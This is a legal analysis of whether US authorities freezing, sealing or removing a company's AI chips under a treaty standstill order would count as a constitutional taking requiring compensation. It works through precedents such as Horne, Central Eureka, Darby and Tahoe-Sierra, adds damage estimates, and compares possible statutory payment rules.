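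Removing the chips is almost certainly a taking. A freeze that leaves them in place is less likely to require compensation, because US courts treat limits on the use of property much more leniently than appropriation. But the stricter the freeze, the more likely it is to count as a taking. A ban on selling the chips probably would not require compensation, while sealing the servers and switching them off is a much closer case. No court has ruled on AI chips, so these conclusions rest on cases about other property, such as raisins, gold mines, eagle feathers and rented homes.

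### Physical and regulatory takings

A *physical taking* occurs when the government appropriates or occupies property, or makes the owner let someone else occupy it. The government must then pay, however small the loss. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords accept cable-television equipment on their buildings. Jean Loretto's roof had a half-inch cable and two small boxes, and state regulators considered $1 a normal payment for such equipment. The Supreme Court held that even this small installation was a taking.

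A *regulatory taking* is a restriction so burdensome that courts treat it as if the government had taken the property. The usual test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. It ruled for the city, and owners usually lose under this test.

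Owners have a stronger takings claim if a rule destroys all of the property's value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state barred him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that a total loss of this kind is automatically a taking, unless the law already prohibited the use when the owner bought the land.

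Most of these cases concern land, but the main authority on movable goods is the Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme to keep raisin prices stable required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, free of charge. The share was 47 per cent in 2002–03 and 30 per cent the next year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused and turned away the government's raisin trucks. The government fined them about $480,000 for the value of the missing raisins and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

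Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the programme physically took the raisins. The Court explained that the government owes compensation when it takes a car, just as when it takes a home. The growers' right to a share of any profits from the government's sales did not change this. By the same reasoning, an owner whose chips were moved to a monitored facility would have a claim even if it could still use them remotely, though the remote access should reduce the compensation.

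The government can also take goods without moving them. Some of the reserve raisins stayed in the handlers' buildings, but the handlers held them for the government, and title had passed to a government committee. If a standstill order transferred title to the chips, or had the company hold them on the agency's behalf, the taking would probably occur when the freeze began, not when the chips were removed.

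The Hornes accepted that the government could have banned the sale of raisins without automatically owing compensation. Government lawyers found this strange, since a grower might lose as much money from a ban as from having the raisins taken. The Supreme Court agreed that the economic effect could be the same, but said the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends". A company could therefore lose more money from a shutdown of 800 chips than from the removal of ten, and still have a weaker claim over the shutdown.

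Removal would be harder to classify as a taking or not if the agency ordered the Ohio company to ship its servers to a privately run monitored site and rent space there. The government would never own or hold the chips, and it could compare the order to rules that make companies store explosives in approved buildings. The company would answer that the order gave another business possession of its hardware, and a court could reasonably agree with either side.

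### The gold mines and the coal mine

Two cases from the Second World War show how much can depend on whether the government takes possession. In October 1942 the United States was short of copper, mining equipment and skilled miners. The War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close, hoping that their workers and machinery would move to more useful mines. Operators had seven days to stop developing new workings and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance.

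The order resembled a full shutdown of a chip cluster in many other ways. It exempted small mines and let owners appeal if it caused them exceptional hardship. Owners had to keep records and let officials inspect them. In November the Board also barred owners from selling certain equipment without permission and required them to file an itemised list of that equipment. These rules stayed in force, with some changes, until June 30, 1945.

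Several mining companies sued, and the Court of Claims held that the government owed compensation to six of them. The government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

The Supreme Court first noted that the government had not taken possession of the mines or their equipment, had not used them, and did not need the gold. The government had only wanted the mines to stop using scarce resources. The companies said the order had taken their right to mine, but the Court answered that a ban on using the equipment would have closed the mines just as effectively. The Court said that losing the most profitable use of property was not necessarily enough for a taking. It added that temporary economic restrictions were insignificant compared with the uncompensated loss of life and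 freedom in war. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought the practical effect was the same as if the government had temporarily taken possession of the mines.

The coal case began seven months after the gold order. On May 1, 1943, President Roosevelt told the Interior Secretary to take possession of coal mines to prevent a national strike. One mine belonged to the Pewee Coal Company. Pewee's officials kept running it, but they had to agree to act as the government's agents. They also had to fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!", according to FindLaw's copy of *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). The government gave up control on October 12.

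All nine justices accepted that this was a taking, but they split five to four over whether the government owed Pewee anything for it. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 while the government was in charge. It was awarded only $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase it had paid to comply with a government board's decision.

The gold companies lost more than two and a half years of production and received nothing, while Pewee kept producing coal and received a small payment. An agency that freezes chips should therefore avoid both formal and actual control. It should not label the racks as government property, put the company's technicians under its command or run the servers for its own purposes.

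*Central Eureka* is the government's best precedent for a full shutdown, but it has two weaknesses. First, the case arose from a wartime order, and a peacetime judge might not accept that a chip treaty justifies the same sacrifice, especially if experts disagree about the danger. Second, the War Production Board had no plan to take the gold mines it closed, whereas the agency would freeze the chips partly so that it could collect them later. The company could therefore describe the freeze as the first stage of an appropriation.

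### Bans on selling goods

A ban on sale has strong legal support even in peacetime. The dealers in the Supreme Court case *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) sold Native American artefacts that contained feathers from eagles and other protected birds. Federal rules banned the sale of these feathers even if they were older than the laws protecting the birds. One reason was that nobody could reliably tell old feathers from new ones, so a dealer could sell feathers from a recently killed eagle as antiques. *United States v. Timothy P. Kornwolf*, a later feather case published by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, quotes and discusses this part of the opinion.

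A chip agency could defend a blanket freeze in a similar way, since inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted training from prohibited training.

The Supreme Court rejected the dealers' argument that the ban had taken their property by denying them any chance to profit from it. It compared ownership to a bundle of rights and held that when an owner holds the full bundle, destroying one right in it is not a taking. The dealers could still keep the artefacts, transport them, give them away or leave them to someone in a will, and they might be able to charge people to see them. The Court also cited Prohibition-era cases in which brewers and distillers had to stop selling stock they already owned.

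A transfer freeze is comparable to the ban on selling feathers. The Ohio company would lose more of its property rights than the feather dealers did, because it could not sell, donate or move its chips. But it could still run them, which is why it bought them.

The restriction on movement creates some risk that a court would find a taking. In *Allard*, the Supreme Court said that a loss of future profits without "any physical property restriction" was weak support for a takings claim. It contrasted the feather ban with a 1922 case, *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon*, in which a state law had stopped a company from removing coal that supported the houses above. An order to leave 800 chips in their room is also a physical restriction. But the coal was worth little to its owner in the ground, whereas a chip can earn money without leaving its rack.

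*Lucas* helps the government more generally. The Supreme Court remarked there that owners of personal property should know that new regulation might make it economically worthless, because states have traditionally controlled commercial dealings closely. Lawyers defending a freeze would quote this remark, but the Court qualified it as applying at least where the property's only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. That describes a brewer's stock of beer much better than a working server. In *Horne*, the Court also confined the remark to regulation and refused to apply it to goods that the government takes away.

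### What a strict freeze leaves the owner

A full shutdown bans sale, movement and use. The company would still possess the chips, could exclude others from them, and would have the prospect of using them later or being paid for them. But it would keep little of what mattered in *Allard*. The feather dealers in that case could still enjoy their artefacts in several ways, while a company can do little with a server it is not allowed to run or sell.

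A freeze is not automatically a taking. The *Lucas* rule on total losses concerned land, and several courts have doubted that it extends to goods. A frozen chip also keeps some value because the freeze will end, and under *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) a temporary halt is not automatically a total loss. The company would therefore probably have to win under the *Penn Central* test.

The owner's case on *economic impact* would be stronger with each stricter level of freeze, as its losses grew from a missed sale under a transfer freeze to all income from the cluster under a full shutdown.

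Its *expectations* would depend on when it bought the chips. If it bought them before anyone had drafted a treaty, no American law at the time limited what it could run on them at home. The government could reply that advanced chips were already subject to export controls and that lawmakers had openly discussed restricting AI. That reply is fairly weak, because export controls give a company little warning that it might be ordered to switch off chips in Ohio. A company that bought its chips after the treaty was public would have a much weaker argument.

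A case about oil barges shows how this factor can favour the government. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required tank vessels to have double hulls and set dates for retiring those without them. Maritrans, which owned single-hulled barges, sued for compensation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most large compensation claims against the federal government, rejected the claim in 2003, partly because shipping had a long history of heavy regulation, which data centres lack.

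The *character* of the action favours the government if the freeze covers every cluster above a threshold and protects the public from a serious danger. It favours the company if the burden falls on a few owners, or if the agency is holding the chips mainly to make them easier to collect.

### Seals and equipment in the hall

A government seal, like the boxes on Loretto's roof, is a small object that the owner doesn't want and may not remove. The company could argue that each of the 100 seals on its server lids is a small occupation. The government would answer that the seals are temporary and only help to enforce a valid rule. The first point would not help it much, because the Supreme Court held after Loretto that how long an occupation lasts affects only the amount of compensation.

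Congress could largely avoid the problem by making the chip holder own the seals. In *Loretto*, the Supreme Court said the case might have been different if landlords had owned the cable equipment, and it did not question laws that require landlords to install mailboxes or smoke detectors. A chip statute could require each holder to buy approved seals, meters and cameras, which inspectors would then fit and test. The holder would own the equipment but could not alter it during the freeze.

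Even if a court found that the seals physically occupied the servers, it would probably award very little, because they cover only a few square centimetres. The greater risk is that seals could shut the owner out. If the agency padlocked the racks and kept the only keys, a judge might conclude that it had taken possession of the chips where they stood. Tamper-evident seals are legally safer because the owner can cut one in an emergency and explain why.

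Even seizure by the government is not always a taking. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors had seized a wholesaler's medicines as evidence against someone else and kept them until they expired. The wholesaler had done nothing wrong, but the Federal Circuit held that it had no takings claim because the government was enforcing criminal law. Two years earlier, in *Acadia Technology v. United States*, the same court had rejected a claim over computer cooling fans that customs officers had seized as suspected counterfeits. The fans had lost much of their value by the time the owners got them back.

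Those decisions would help an agency that sealed a particular hall because it suspected secret training. They fit a general freeze less well, since the agency would not be investigating the owners. Oddly, a company under suspicion could therefore have a weaker claim to compensation than one that nobody had accused.

### Inspectors' access

Inspectors would also need to enter the hall, probably many times. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a California regulation gave union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking because it gave outsiders a right to enter that overrode the owners' right to exclude them. It made no difference that the organisers came only some of the time, and the Court cited an earlier case about military planes flying low over a chicken farm, where only 4 per cent of take-offs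 and 7 per cent of landings at the nearby airport used that route.

A statute that let treaty inspectors into a private data hall at any time during a 120-day freeze would look quite similar. But the Supreme Court said that several kinds of entry are not takings. One is an isolated trespass, though regular inspections would be hard to describe that way. A more useful exception covers reasonable searches. Owners have never had a right to exclude officials making a reasonable search, so one that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes no property right from them.

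The agency may need a warrant anyway, and having one would also help it against a takings claim. If a judge authorises the visits, the tests and the equipment that inspectors leave behind, the company has a much weaker argument that the government took a right of access. A warrant for one visit might not cover a camera that stays for four months, so the application should describe the whole arrangement.

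The government can also make access a condition of a benefit, such as a permit. Under the test summarised in OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the condition must have an "essential nexus" with the purpose of the underlying rule and be roughly proportionate. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer worried that the decision could threaten inspections of everything from food to preschools. According to Lewis & Clark Law School, the majority answered that health and safety inspections would generally fall within the exception for benefits.

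This exception could cover licences under a standstill order. If a hospital group wanted a licence for faster connections between its servers, the agency could reasonably require extra inspections of how it used them. Calling ordinary ownership of chips a benefit would be riskier. In *Horne*, the government argued that growers gave up raisins in return for permission to sell the rest. The Supreme Court refused to treat selling one's own produce as a special privilege, and a court could say the same about running one's own computers.

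### The landlord's claim after *Darby*

The Ohio company's landlord might have the strongest claim during a freeze. If the company stopped paying rent and the landlord still had to keep its servers in the hall, the situation would be close to the one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), a Federal Circuit case about the pandemic ban on evictions.

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, temporarily barred landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay. The tenants still owed the rent. After several extensions, the ban ended in August 2021, when the Supreme Court let a ruling against it take effect. A group of landlords sued for compensation, and the government moved to dismiss the case.

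The government relied on *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that rent control for mobile-home parks was not a physical taking. It reasoned that the park owners had invited their tenants and the law only regulated the relationship between them. The Federal Circuit distinguished *Yee* because those owners could still evict tenants who didn't pay. It found the CDC's order closer to *Cedar Point*, in which making a farm admit union organisers for a few hours was a taking. The judges could not see why making a landlord house someone who paid nothing would not also be a taking.

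The Federal Circuit also rejected, by two votes to one, the argument that the government owed nothing because the CDC had exceeded its powers. It held that an unlawful order can still create a duty to pay if officials issued it in good faith, within the normal scope of their duties, and Congress had not clearly ruled out such an order. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that only Congress can commit public money and that the landlords should have asked a court to stop the ban instead of waiting to claim compensation.

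That part of the ruling matters for the emergency powers a president might use to freeze chips. Suppose officials interpreted the Defense Production Act broadly enough to cover a standstill, and a court later held that they had misread it. The order would end, but the government might still have to pay for any physical taking that had already occurred.

The decision has survived so far. In June 2025 the Federal Circuit voted seven to three against rehearing the case, and the government did not go to the Supreme Court by its November deadline, according to Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*. By the end of August 2026 the case included 2,633 claims, and the two sides were discussing a settlement, Multifamily Dive reported. Earlier complaints had asked for $26 billion, but one of the landlords' lawyers expected the government to pay closer to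 $1 billion.

*Darby* was a ruling on whether the case could proceed, and other appeals courts disagree with it. The Supreme Court declined to hear a case about Los Angeles's eviction ban that could have settled the disagreement. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the Court's conflicting decisions had caused the split, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case*.

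The ruling helps a chip owner less than it helps the landlord. The Ohio company would not have to accommodate anyone else's property, and the Federal Circuit repeated *Horne*'s distinction between appropriating goods and restricting their sale. The landlord would have to keep 100 servers that it had a right to remove from its property. The simplest solution is for the agency to pay the rent if the company stops paying. The agency could also let the landlord end the lease and move the chips straight to a monitored site.

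### The government's defences

If the company sued, the government would probably argue that it owes no compensation when it protects the public from danger. The classic case is *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Salina for about $10,000, and its value fell to at most $2,500 when Kansas banned making beer. The Supreme Court held that a state does not take property when it forbids a use that it considers harmful to public health, morals or safety.

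*Mugler* supports a ban on dangerous training, even if the owner bought its equipment lawfully and the equipment has no defect, as was true of the brewer and his vats. But the Supreme Court stressed that the brewer could still sell the brewery or use it for lawful purposes. A full shutdown would prevent the Ohio company from doing either with its equipment. It would also stop work that nobody considers dangerous, such as running a hospital's software. The government would have to show that it could not stop the harmful use without also stopping the harmless work, which is difficult if unplugging the cables would stop only the harmful use.

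Another defence is that the owner never had the right it claims to have lost. The Federal Circuit accepted this in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a case about bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In December 2018 the government decided they counted as machine guns and told owners to destroy or surrender them without compensation. The court found no taking because federal law had long banned new machine guns and let officials interpret the ban, so owners had bought their bump stocks subject to the risk that officials would decide the ban covered them.

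In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns. That decision weakens *McCutchen*, which would apply poorly to chips anyway because no federal statute banned the private ownership or domestic use of H100s when the Ohio company bought them. Congress could pass a standing law now that makes chips subject to a later freeze, which would give future buyers fair warning. The government could still lose, since the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying land after a restriction took effect does not automatically defeat a takings claim.

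Owners of other banned gun equipment have also struggled to win compensation. In 2022 Rhode Island banned magazines that hold more than ten rounds and gave owners 180 days to comply. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the owners' takings claim in *Ocean State Tactical v. Rhode Island* (2024), and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The owners could alter their magazines to hold fewer rounds or sell them to someone who could lawfully have them. A chip owner under a full shutdown would have no similar choice, although a freeze that allowed limited use would be somewhat like altering a magazine to hold fewer rounds.

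The last defence comes from sanctions law. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), Treasury had listed a Cypriot businessman as an agent of the Libyan government. The listing stopped him from exercising stock options in an American company before they expired. The Federal Circuit held that the government had not taken the options, because sanctions that serve important national-security interests can harm private property without requiring compensation.

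The government could cite *Paradissiotis* to argue that a chip freeze is another national-security measure that temporarily blocks property. But Paradissiotis lost his options because of his alleged connection with a hostile state, which the sanctions were meant to pressure. The Ohio company has no such connection. The case would help the government much more if the agency froze chips belonging to a sanctioned foreign company.

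### How the rules apply to each level of freeze

The table assumes that the order lasts 120 days and covers every cluster above the treaty's threshold, and that the owner bought its chips lawfully before the treaty. The confidence levels are judgements about how a US court would probably rule.

| Measure | Most relevant authority | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer freeze | *Allard* and *Penn Central* | Not a taking | High |
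| Limited-use freeze | *Penn Central* and *Mugler* | Probably not a taking | Moderate |
| Full shutdown with tamper-evident seals | *Central Eureka* and *Penn Central* | Slightly more likely not to be a taking | Low |
| Full shutdown with the agency controlling access to the chips | *Pewee* and *Horne* | Probably a physical taking | Moderate |
| Landlord forced to house servers without rent | *Darby* | Probably a physical taking of the landlord's space | Moderate |
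| Removal to a government-controlled facility | *Horne* | Physical taking | High |

Confidence is only moderate for the limited-use freeze because its effects vary so much between owners. A company that serves text models from single servers might hardly be affected, while a start-up whose business is training models could lose all of its revenue. If the start-up sued, a judge might see little difference between the freeze and a full shutdown.

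The result for the full shutdown could depend on how well the agency explains why nothing milder would work. If the company had refused to disconnect its servers, the agency could defend the shutdown as a response to that refusal. The shutdown would be harder to defend if the agency had sealed every hall on the first day simply because that was easier to check.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

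European law draws a similar line, though it puts less weight on possession. Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights distinguishes between depriving people of their possessions and controlling how they use them. A state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. A control on use must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's, and compensation is only one factor. A chip freeze in Britain or the Netherlands would probably count as a control on use. Removal might too, if its purpose was to enforce a ban. In *AGOSI v. United Kingdom* (1986), British customs kept gold coins that smugglers had obtained from a German company with a bad cheque. The company still owned the coins and had not taken part in the smuggling. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless treated the forfeiture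 as part of a control on the use of such coins, because it enforced an import ban, and found no violation.

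## What a long freeze costs and when compensation starts

A standstill order that costs the Ohio company little in its first week could cost it several million dollars by the fourth month. US courts consider how long a restriction lasts when they decide whether the government has taken property, but they have never set a number of days after which the government must pay. Unless Congress provided otherwise, the company would probably bear most of the loss from a 120-day freeze. Its claim for compensation would be stronger if the freeze lasted more than a year. If officials then removed the chips, the two sides would also have to settle when the government began to owe money.

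### How long a ban can last

The leading case on temporary bans is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, was losing its clarity because roads and buildings sent more nutrients into the water. In August 1981, a two-state planning agency banned nearly all construction on the most sensitive land while it wrote a regional plan. The agency missed its deadline, imposed a stricter ban and finished the plan in April 1984, 32 months after the first ban began. Landowners argued that a ban on all economic use was automatically a taking, however short.

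The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that ownership extends over time as well as space, so a court must consider the whole of it, not just the months under the ban. Otherwise, every wait for a building permit would count as a total loss. But the Court left open the possibility that a temporary ban could be a taking. Length is one factor in the *Penn Central* test, and the Court accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". It tolerated 32 months here because the trial judge had found that the agency reasonably needed them.

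A 120-day freeze is well under a year, but chips age much faster than land. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a lot "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted", but a chip would be four months older when the freeze ended. According to the trial judge, Tahoe owners typically waited 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so the ban took up about 11 per cent of that time. If an H100 has a useful life of five years, close to what large cloud companies assume in their accounts, a freeze of a little over six months would use up the same share.

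The reason for the delay also differs. The Supreme Court wanted officials to have time to study the lake and listen to owners, and feared that having to pay owners for every day of delay would make officials rush. A chip agency would mostly be waiting for trucks and secure buildings, and a judge might be less patient with that. The Court also argued that without a moratorium, landowners would have hurried to build before the plan was ready. That argument applies better to chips, because chip holders would similarly hurry to sell their chips or train models on them.

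Repeated extensions are a further risk for the government. The landowners complained of "rolling moratoria", but the Court had not agreed to consider that argument, so it remains open. In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist put the freeze at almost six years, because a court order also blocked construction after 1984. He pointed out that the second ban began as a 90-day measure.

State laws on building moratoria, as the Supreme Court described them in 2002, suggest how long a freeze legislators considered reasonable. Oregon allowed 120 days with one six-month extension, Colorado allowed six months, and California started with 45 days and capped the total at two years. A chip order of 120 days with a single 60-day renewal would last at most 180 days, near the short end of that range.

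If a court did find that a freeze was a taking, the government could not avoid paying by lifting it. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), a county had temporarily banned rebuilding at a church's campground after a flood destroyed it. The Supreme Court held that once a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even after repealing it.

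The Court did not decide whether the county's ban was a taking, and noted that a safety regulation might not count as one. California's courts then found no taking, even though the ban had lasted more than six years before a permanent one replaced it. Government lawyers would cite that ruling to defend a chip freeze as a safety measure. The company could reply that the canyon had already flooded, whereas experts still disagree about the danger from AI training.

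### When delay becomes a taking

The Federal Circuit accepts that "extraordinary delay" by officials can be a taking, but owners rarely prove it. In *Wyatt v. United States* (2001), a coal company and its landowners blamed a federal agency for years of delay over a mining permit. The court reversed a trial court ruling in their favor, largely because the company had been slow to supply technical information. It added that it would rarely find a taking through delay unless officials had acted in bad faith.

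*Bass Enterprises v. United States* (2004) is closer to a chip freeze. Bass held oil and gas leases beside an underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. For 45 months, the government refused to let it drill while officials decided whether public safety required acquiring the leases. They decided that it did not. The Federal Circuit held that the wait was not a taking.

A chip agency could cite *Bass* to argue that it may stop an owner from using property while deciding whether to acquire it. But after 45 months, the oil was still in the ground for Bass to drill. An H100 left idle for 45 months would lose three-quarters of a five-year working life.

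*Acadia Technology, Inc. v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2006, shows how much value electronics can lose during a delay. Customs officers seized 20,923 cooling fans in 1997 and 1998 because they suspected that a safety mark was counterfeit. Within months, the importers asked for a court hearing, but the government did not file its case until October 2002 and dropped it a year later. The fans were worth about $125,130 when officers seized them. By the time the importers got them back, they were obsolete and worth about $41,000 as scrap.

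The importers asked for the difference and received nothing. The Federal Circuit held that an unreasonable delay does not turn such a seizure into a taking. The importers had conceded that they would have no claim if the delay had been reasonable. The judges concluded that the importers were really complaining about unlawful conduct, for which the remedy is a due-process claim. An owner can ask a district court to order the government to return the goods or start forfeiture proceedings, but cannot get damages from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for the due-process violation.

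*Acadia* is mainly a practical warning for owners whom the agency does not suspect of cheating. If removal is late, the Ohio company should go to court early for an order requiring the agency to collect the chips or release them, rather than wait for the freeze to end and then ask for the lost value.

### What 120 days of 800 chips are worth

When the government does take property temporarily, it normally owes market rent. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Army took over part of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors held on a long lease. The government wanted to pay the long-term rent for empty space. The Supreme Court held that it owed what a temporary occupier would pay, taking into account that General Motors had to clear out its equipment.

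For the Ohio company, the calculation starts with 800 chips × 24 hours × 120 days, or 2,304,000 chip-hours, worth $5.76 million at an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour. Actual rents were higher in mid-October 2026. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports $2.74 for an index of deals with specialist cloud companies and $3.53 for the median advertised price.

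| Basis | Rent per chip-hour | 800 chips for 120 days | Share of $25 million purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | $2.50 | $5.76 million | 23% |
| Transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $6.31 million | 25% |
| Advertised, October 2026 | $3.53 | $8.13 million | 33% |

The transaction price is better evidence than the advertised price, since there may be no customer for some advertised chips. The purchase price is based on the 2025 figure from Scher and colleagues, and used chips would probably sell for less.

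Any figure from October could soon be out of date. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while the prices AI companies charge their users plunged. Since then, servers have gone unsold and rents have fallen, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A treaty would disturb the market further, because a ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips and freezing thousands of clusters would reduce supply. Courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the government's own project, so the company's expert would probably use rents from before the treaty became likely.

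The $6.31 million figure also depends on every chip earning money every hour. If customers normally rented 70 per cent of the capacity, the loss would be $4.42 million. A full shutdown would also save the company at most about $320,000 in electricity, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, so the net loss would be around $4.1 million. Under a limited-use freeze, the company would lose only the difference between its normal income and what it could still earn.

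Long contracts could reduce the loss more. *Adding It Up*, an advisory firm's newsletter, reported that customers with contracts of five years or more paid between a quarter and just under half as much per megawatt of data-centre capacity as customers with contracts of three to six months (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If the same gap applied to H100s, the Ohio company's loss on a five-year contract might be $1.6 million to $3.1 million. The comparison involves very large sites, so the gap could be smaller for 800 older chips. The company would cite *General Motors* to claim the short-term price, and the government would answer that the company would not have earned that price.

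### Losses that the owner usually bears

**Depreciation.** If chips lose a fifth of their original price each year, $25 million of them lose about $1.64 million in 120 days. The company could not normally claim this on top of the rent, because market rent already covers the equipment's ageing. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the owner received rent plus an award for damage beyond ordinary wear. By analogy, a chip owner could claim for a server that inspectors broke, but not for value lost because a faster chip was released during the freeze. If a court found no taking, the owner would bear the whole fall in value.

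**Loan payments** continue while the chips are idle. A company with a $15 million bank loan at 9 per cent interest would owe about $444,000 in interest over 120 days, plus any principal that fell due. A rental award is meant to cover such costs, so the company could not claim the interest separately. It also usually couldn't claim for the consequences of a default, such as a higher interest rate on its next loan.

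**Lost customers** are the hardest loss to recover. A hospital group or start-up that moves to another cloud provider in the first month may never return. US law generally requires compensation for the property taken, not for the business that depended on it. *Kimball Laundry* is a narrow exception. The laundry had no other plant, so it could not serve its customers while the Army used the building. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the owner could also seek compensation for the lost value of its delivery routes. The Ohio company could make a similar claim after a full shutdown, but it would first have to prove a taking, and its case would differ from *Kimball Laundry*, where the Army had occupied and run the plant.

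The customers would have even less chance of compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate well below the market price. It lost that deal when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A start-up that had reserved 200 of the Ohio company's chips at a good price would probably be owed nothing either.

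A company with a strong claim could still fail before it was paid. The Tahoe lawsuit took 18 years, according to CP&DR, a California planning publication. Courts add interest to compensation for the time an owner waits, but it would arrive too late to keep a start-up from closing in the second month of a freeze.

### When the freeze ends in removal

Removing the chips almost certainly requires payment, as the raisin growers' case suggests. The government must pay what the chips are worth on the date of the taking, which could be the day the freeze begins or the day the chips are removed. If prices fall during the freeze, the company will argue for the earlier date.

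Federal cases about land support the later date. *Danforth v. United States* (1939) concerned farmland in Missouri that the government wanted for a floodway. The owner argued that the taking began when Congress approved the project or when work on a levee started. The Supreme Court held that planning a project does not take the land it will need, and that changes in the land's value during that time are a normal risk of ownership. It held that the taking would occur when the government paid, unless the government had taken possession earlier.

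*Kirby Forest Industries v. United States* (1984) applied the same rule to timberland in Texas. The government sued in 1978 to acquire the land for a nature preserve but did not pay until 1982. The Supreme Court again treated the date of payment as the date of the taking. It also held that the owner must be able to ask for more money if the land had risen in value since the court valued it.

The reasoning in *Kirby* is more useful to a chip owner than the result. The Court stressed that until the government paid, Kirby could have cut the trees, developed the land or sold it. A company under a full shutdown can't use or sell its chips. The Court also acknowledged that severely limiting an owner's ability to use property or earn income from it can be a taking even before title transfers.

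The company could therefore argue that the freeze and the removal are a single taking that began on the first day of the freeze. The agency froze the chips to collect them, and the company never regained the right to use or transfer them in between. If the government could value the chips at the later date, it could leave them to lose value in the company's hall and then pay the lower price.

The government would reply that the two steps have different purposes. The freeze prevents dangerous training and smuggling, and would be justified even if no chips were ever removed. Some clusters would never move, and the agency would release others when the order expired. In *Bass*, too, the government stopped the drilling while it considered acquiring the leases, and ultimately did not acquire them.

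The government's reply is convincing for a transfer freeze, because the company keeps earning from the chips until they leave. It is much weaker for a full shutdown in which the order already names the removal date. If the agency also took possession of the chips in the hall, the earlier date would probably apply. In *United States v. Dow* (1958), the Supreme Court held that when the government takes possession of a property before it finishes condemning it, the taking dates from the day of possession.

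California's Supreme Court took a middle position in *Klopping v. City of Whittier* (1972). The city had started to condemn land for parking, dropped the case a year later, and announced that it intended to try again. The owners said the threat had cost them rent. The court held that owners can recover such losses if a public body delays unreasonably after announcing that it will condemn their property, or acts unreasonably in some other way before condemning it. Under a similar rule for chips, the owner would bear the ordinary cost of a 120-day freeze, and the agency would pay for a delay it could not justify. *Klopping* rests on California's constitution, so it does not bind federal courts.

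The next table shows how much compensation would be due under each view after a 120-day full shutdown. It assumes that the chips were worth $25 million at the start and lost a fifth of that amount each year, with rent at $2.74 and interest at 5 per cent.

| How a court might view the two steps | What the government pays | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One taking, at removal | Value at removal | $23.4 million |
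| One taking, at the start of the freeze | Value at the start, plus interest | $25.4 million |
| A temporary taking, then a permanent one | Rent for 120 days, plus value at removal | $29.7 million |

The choice of date is therefore worth about $2 million to the company, while a separate payment for the freeze is worth more than $6 million. The company cannot have both the earlier date and the rent, because it would be charging the government rent on chips the government had already bought. The rent alone for a year-long freeze would come to $19.2 million. An agency that expects to owe rent and knows it will need a year would do better to buy the chips at the outset.

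### Three ways to write the payment rule

Congress can answer these questions in the statute and offer owners more than the Constitution requires. It can't force them to accept less, because the Supreme Court held in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893) that judges decide what compensation is just. A price set in the statute would therefore be an offer, and an owner could refuse it and go to court.

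The cheapest choice is *no payment* before removal. It is probably constitutional for a transfer freeze and might also be for a short shutdown. But at $2.74 an hour each, 800 working chips bring in $52,608 a day, which an owner could keep earning by not declaring them. The agency would also have little financial reason to hurry, since the owner would bear almost all the cost of each extra day.

The second choice is *payment after a set number of days*. If rent started after Day 60, the Ohio company would receive $3.16 million for a 120-day shutdown. The agency would then pay another $52,608 for each day it was late, so officials would have to defend the delay in their budget. Owners who stall by locking inspectors out or hiding the paperwork for removal should lose the rent for those days. Rent should cover only the income the order prevents. At the October price, 100,000 idle H100s would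 cost $6.6 million a day, but the MIRI draft lets most sites of that size keep running existing models once inspectors are watching.

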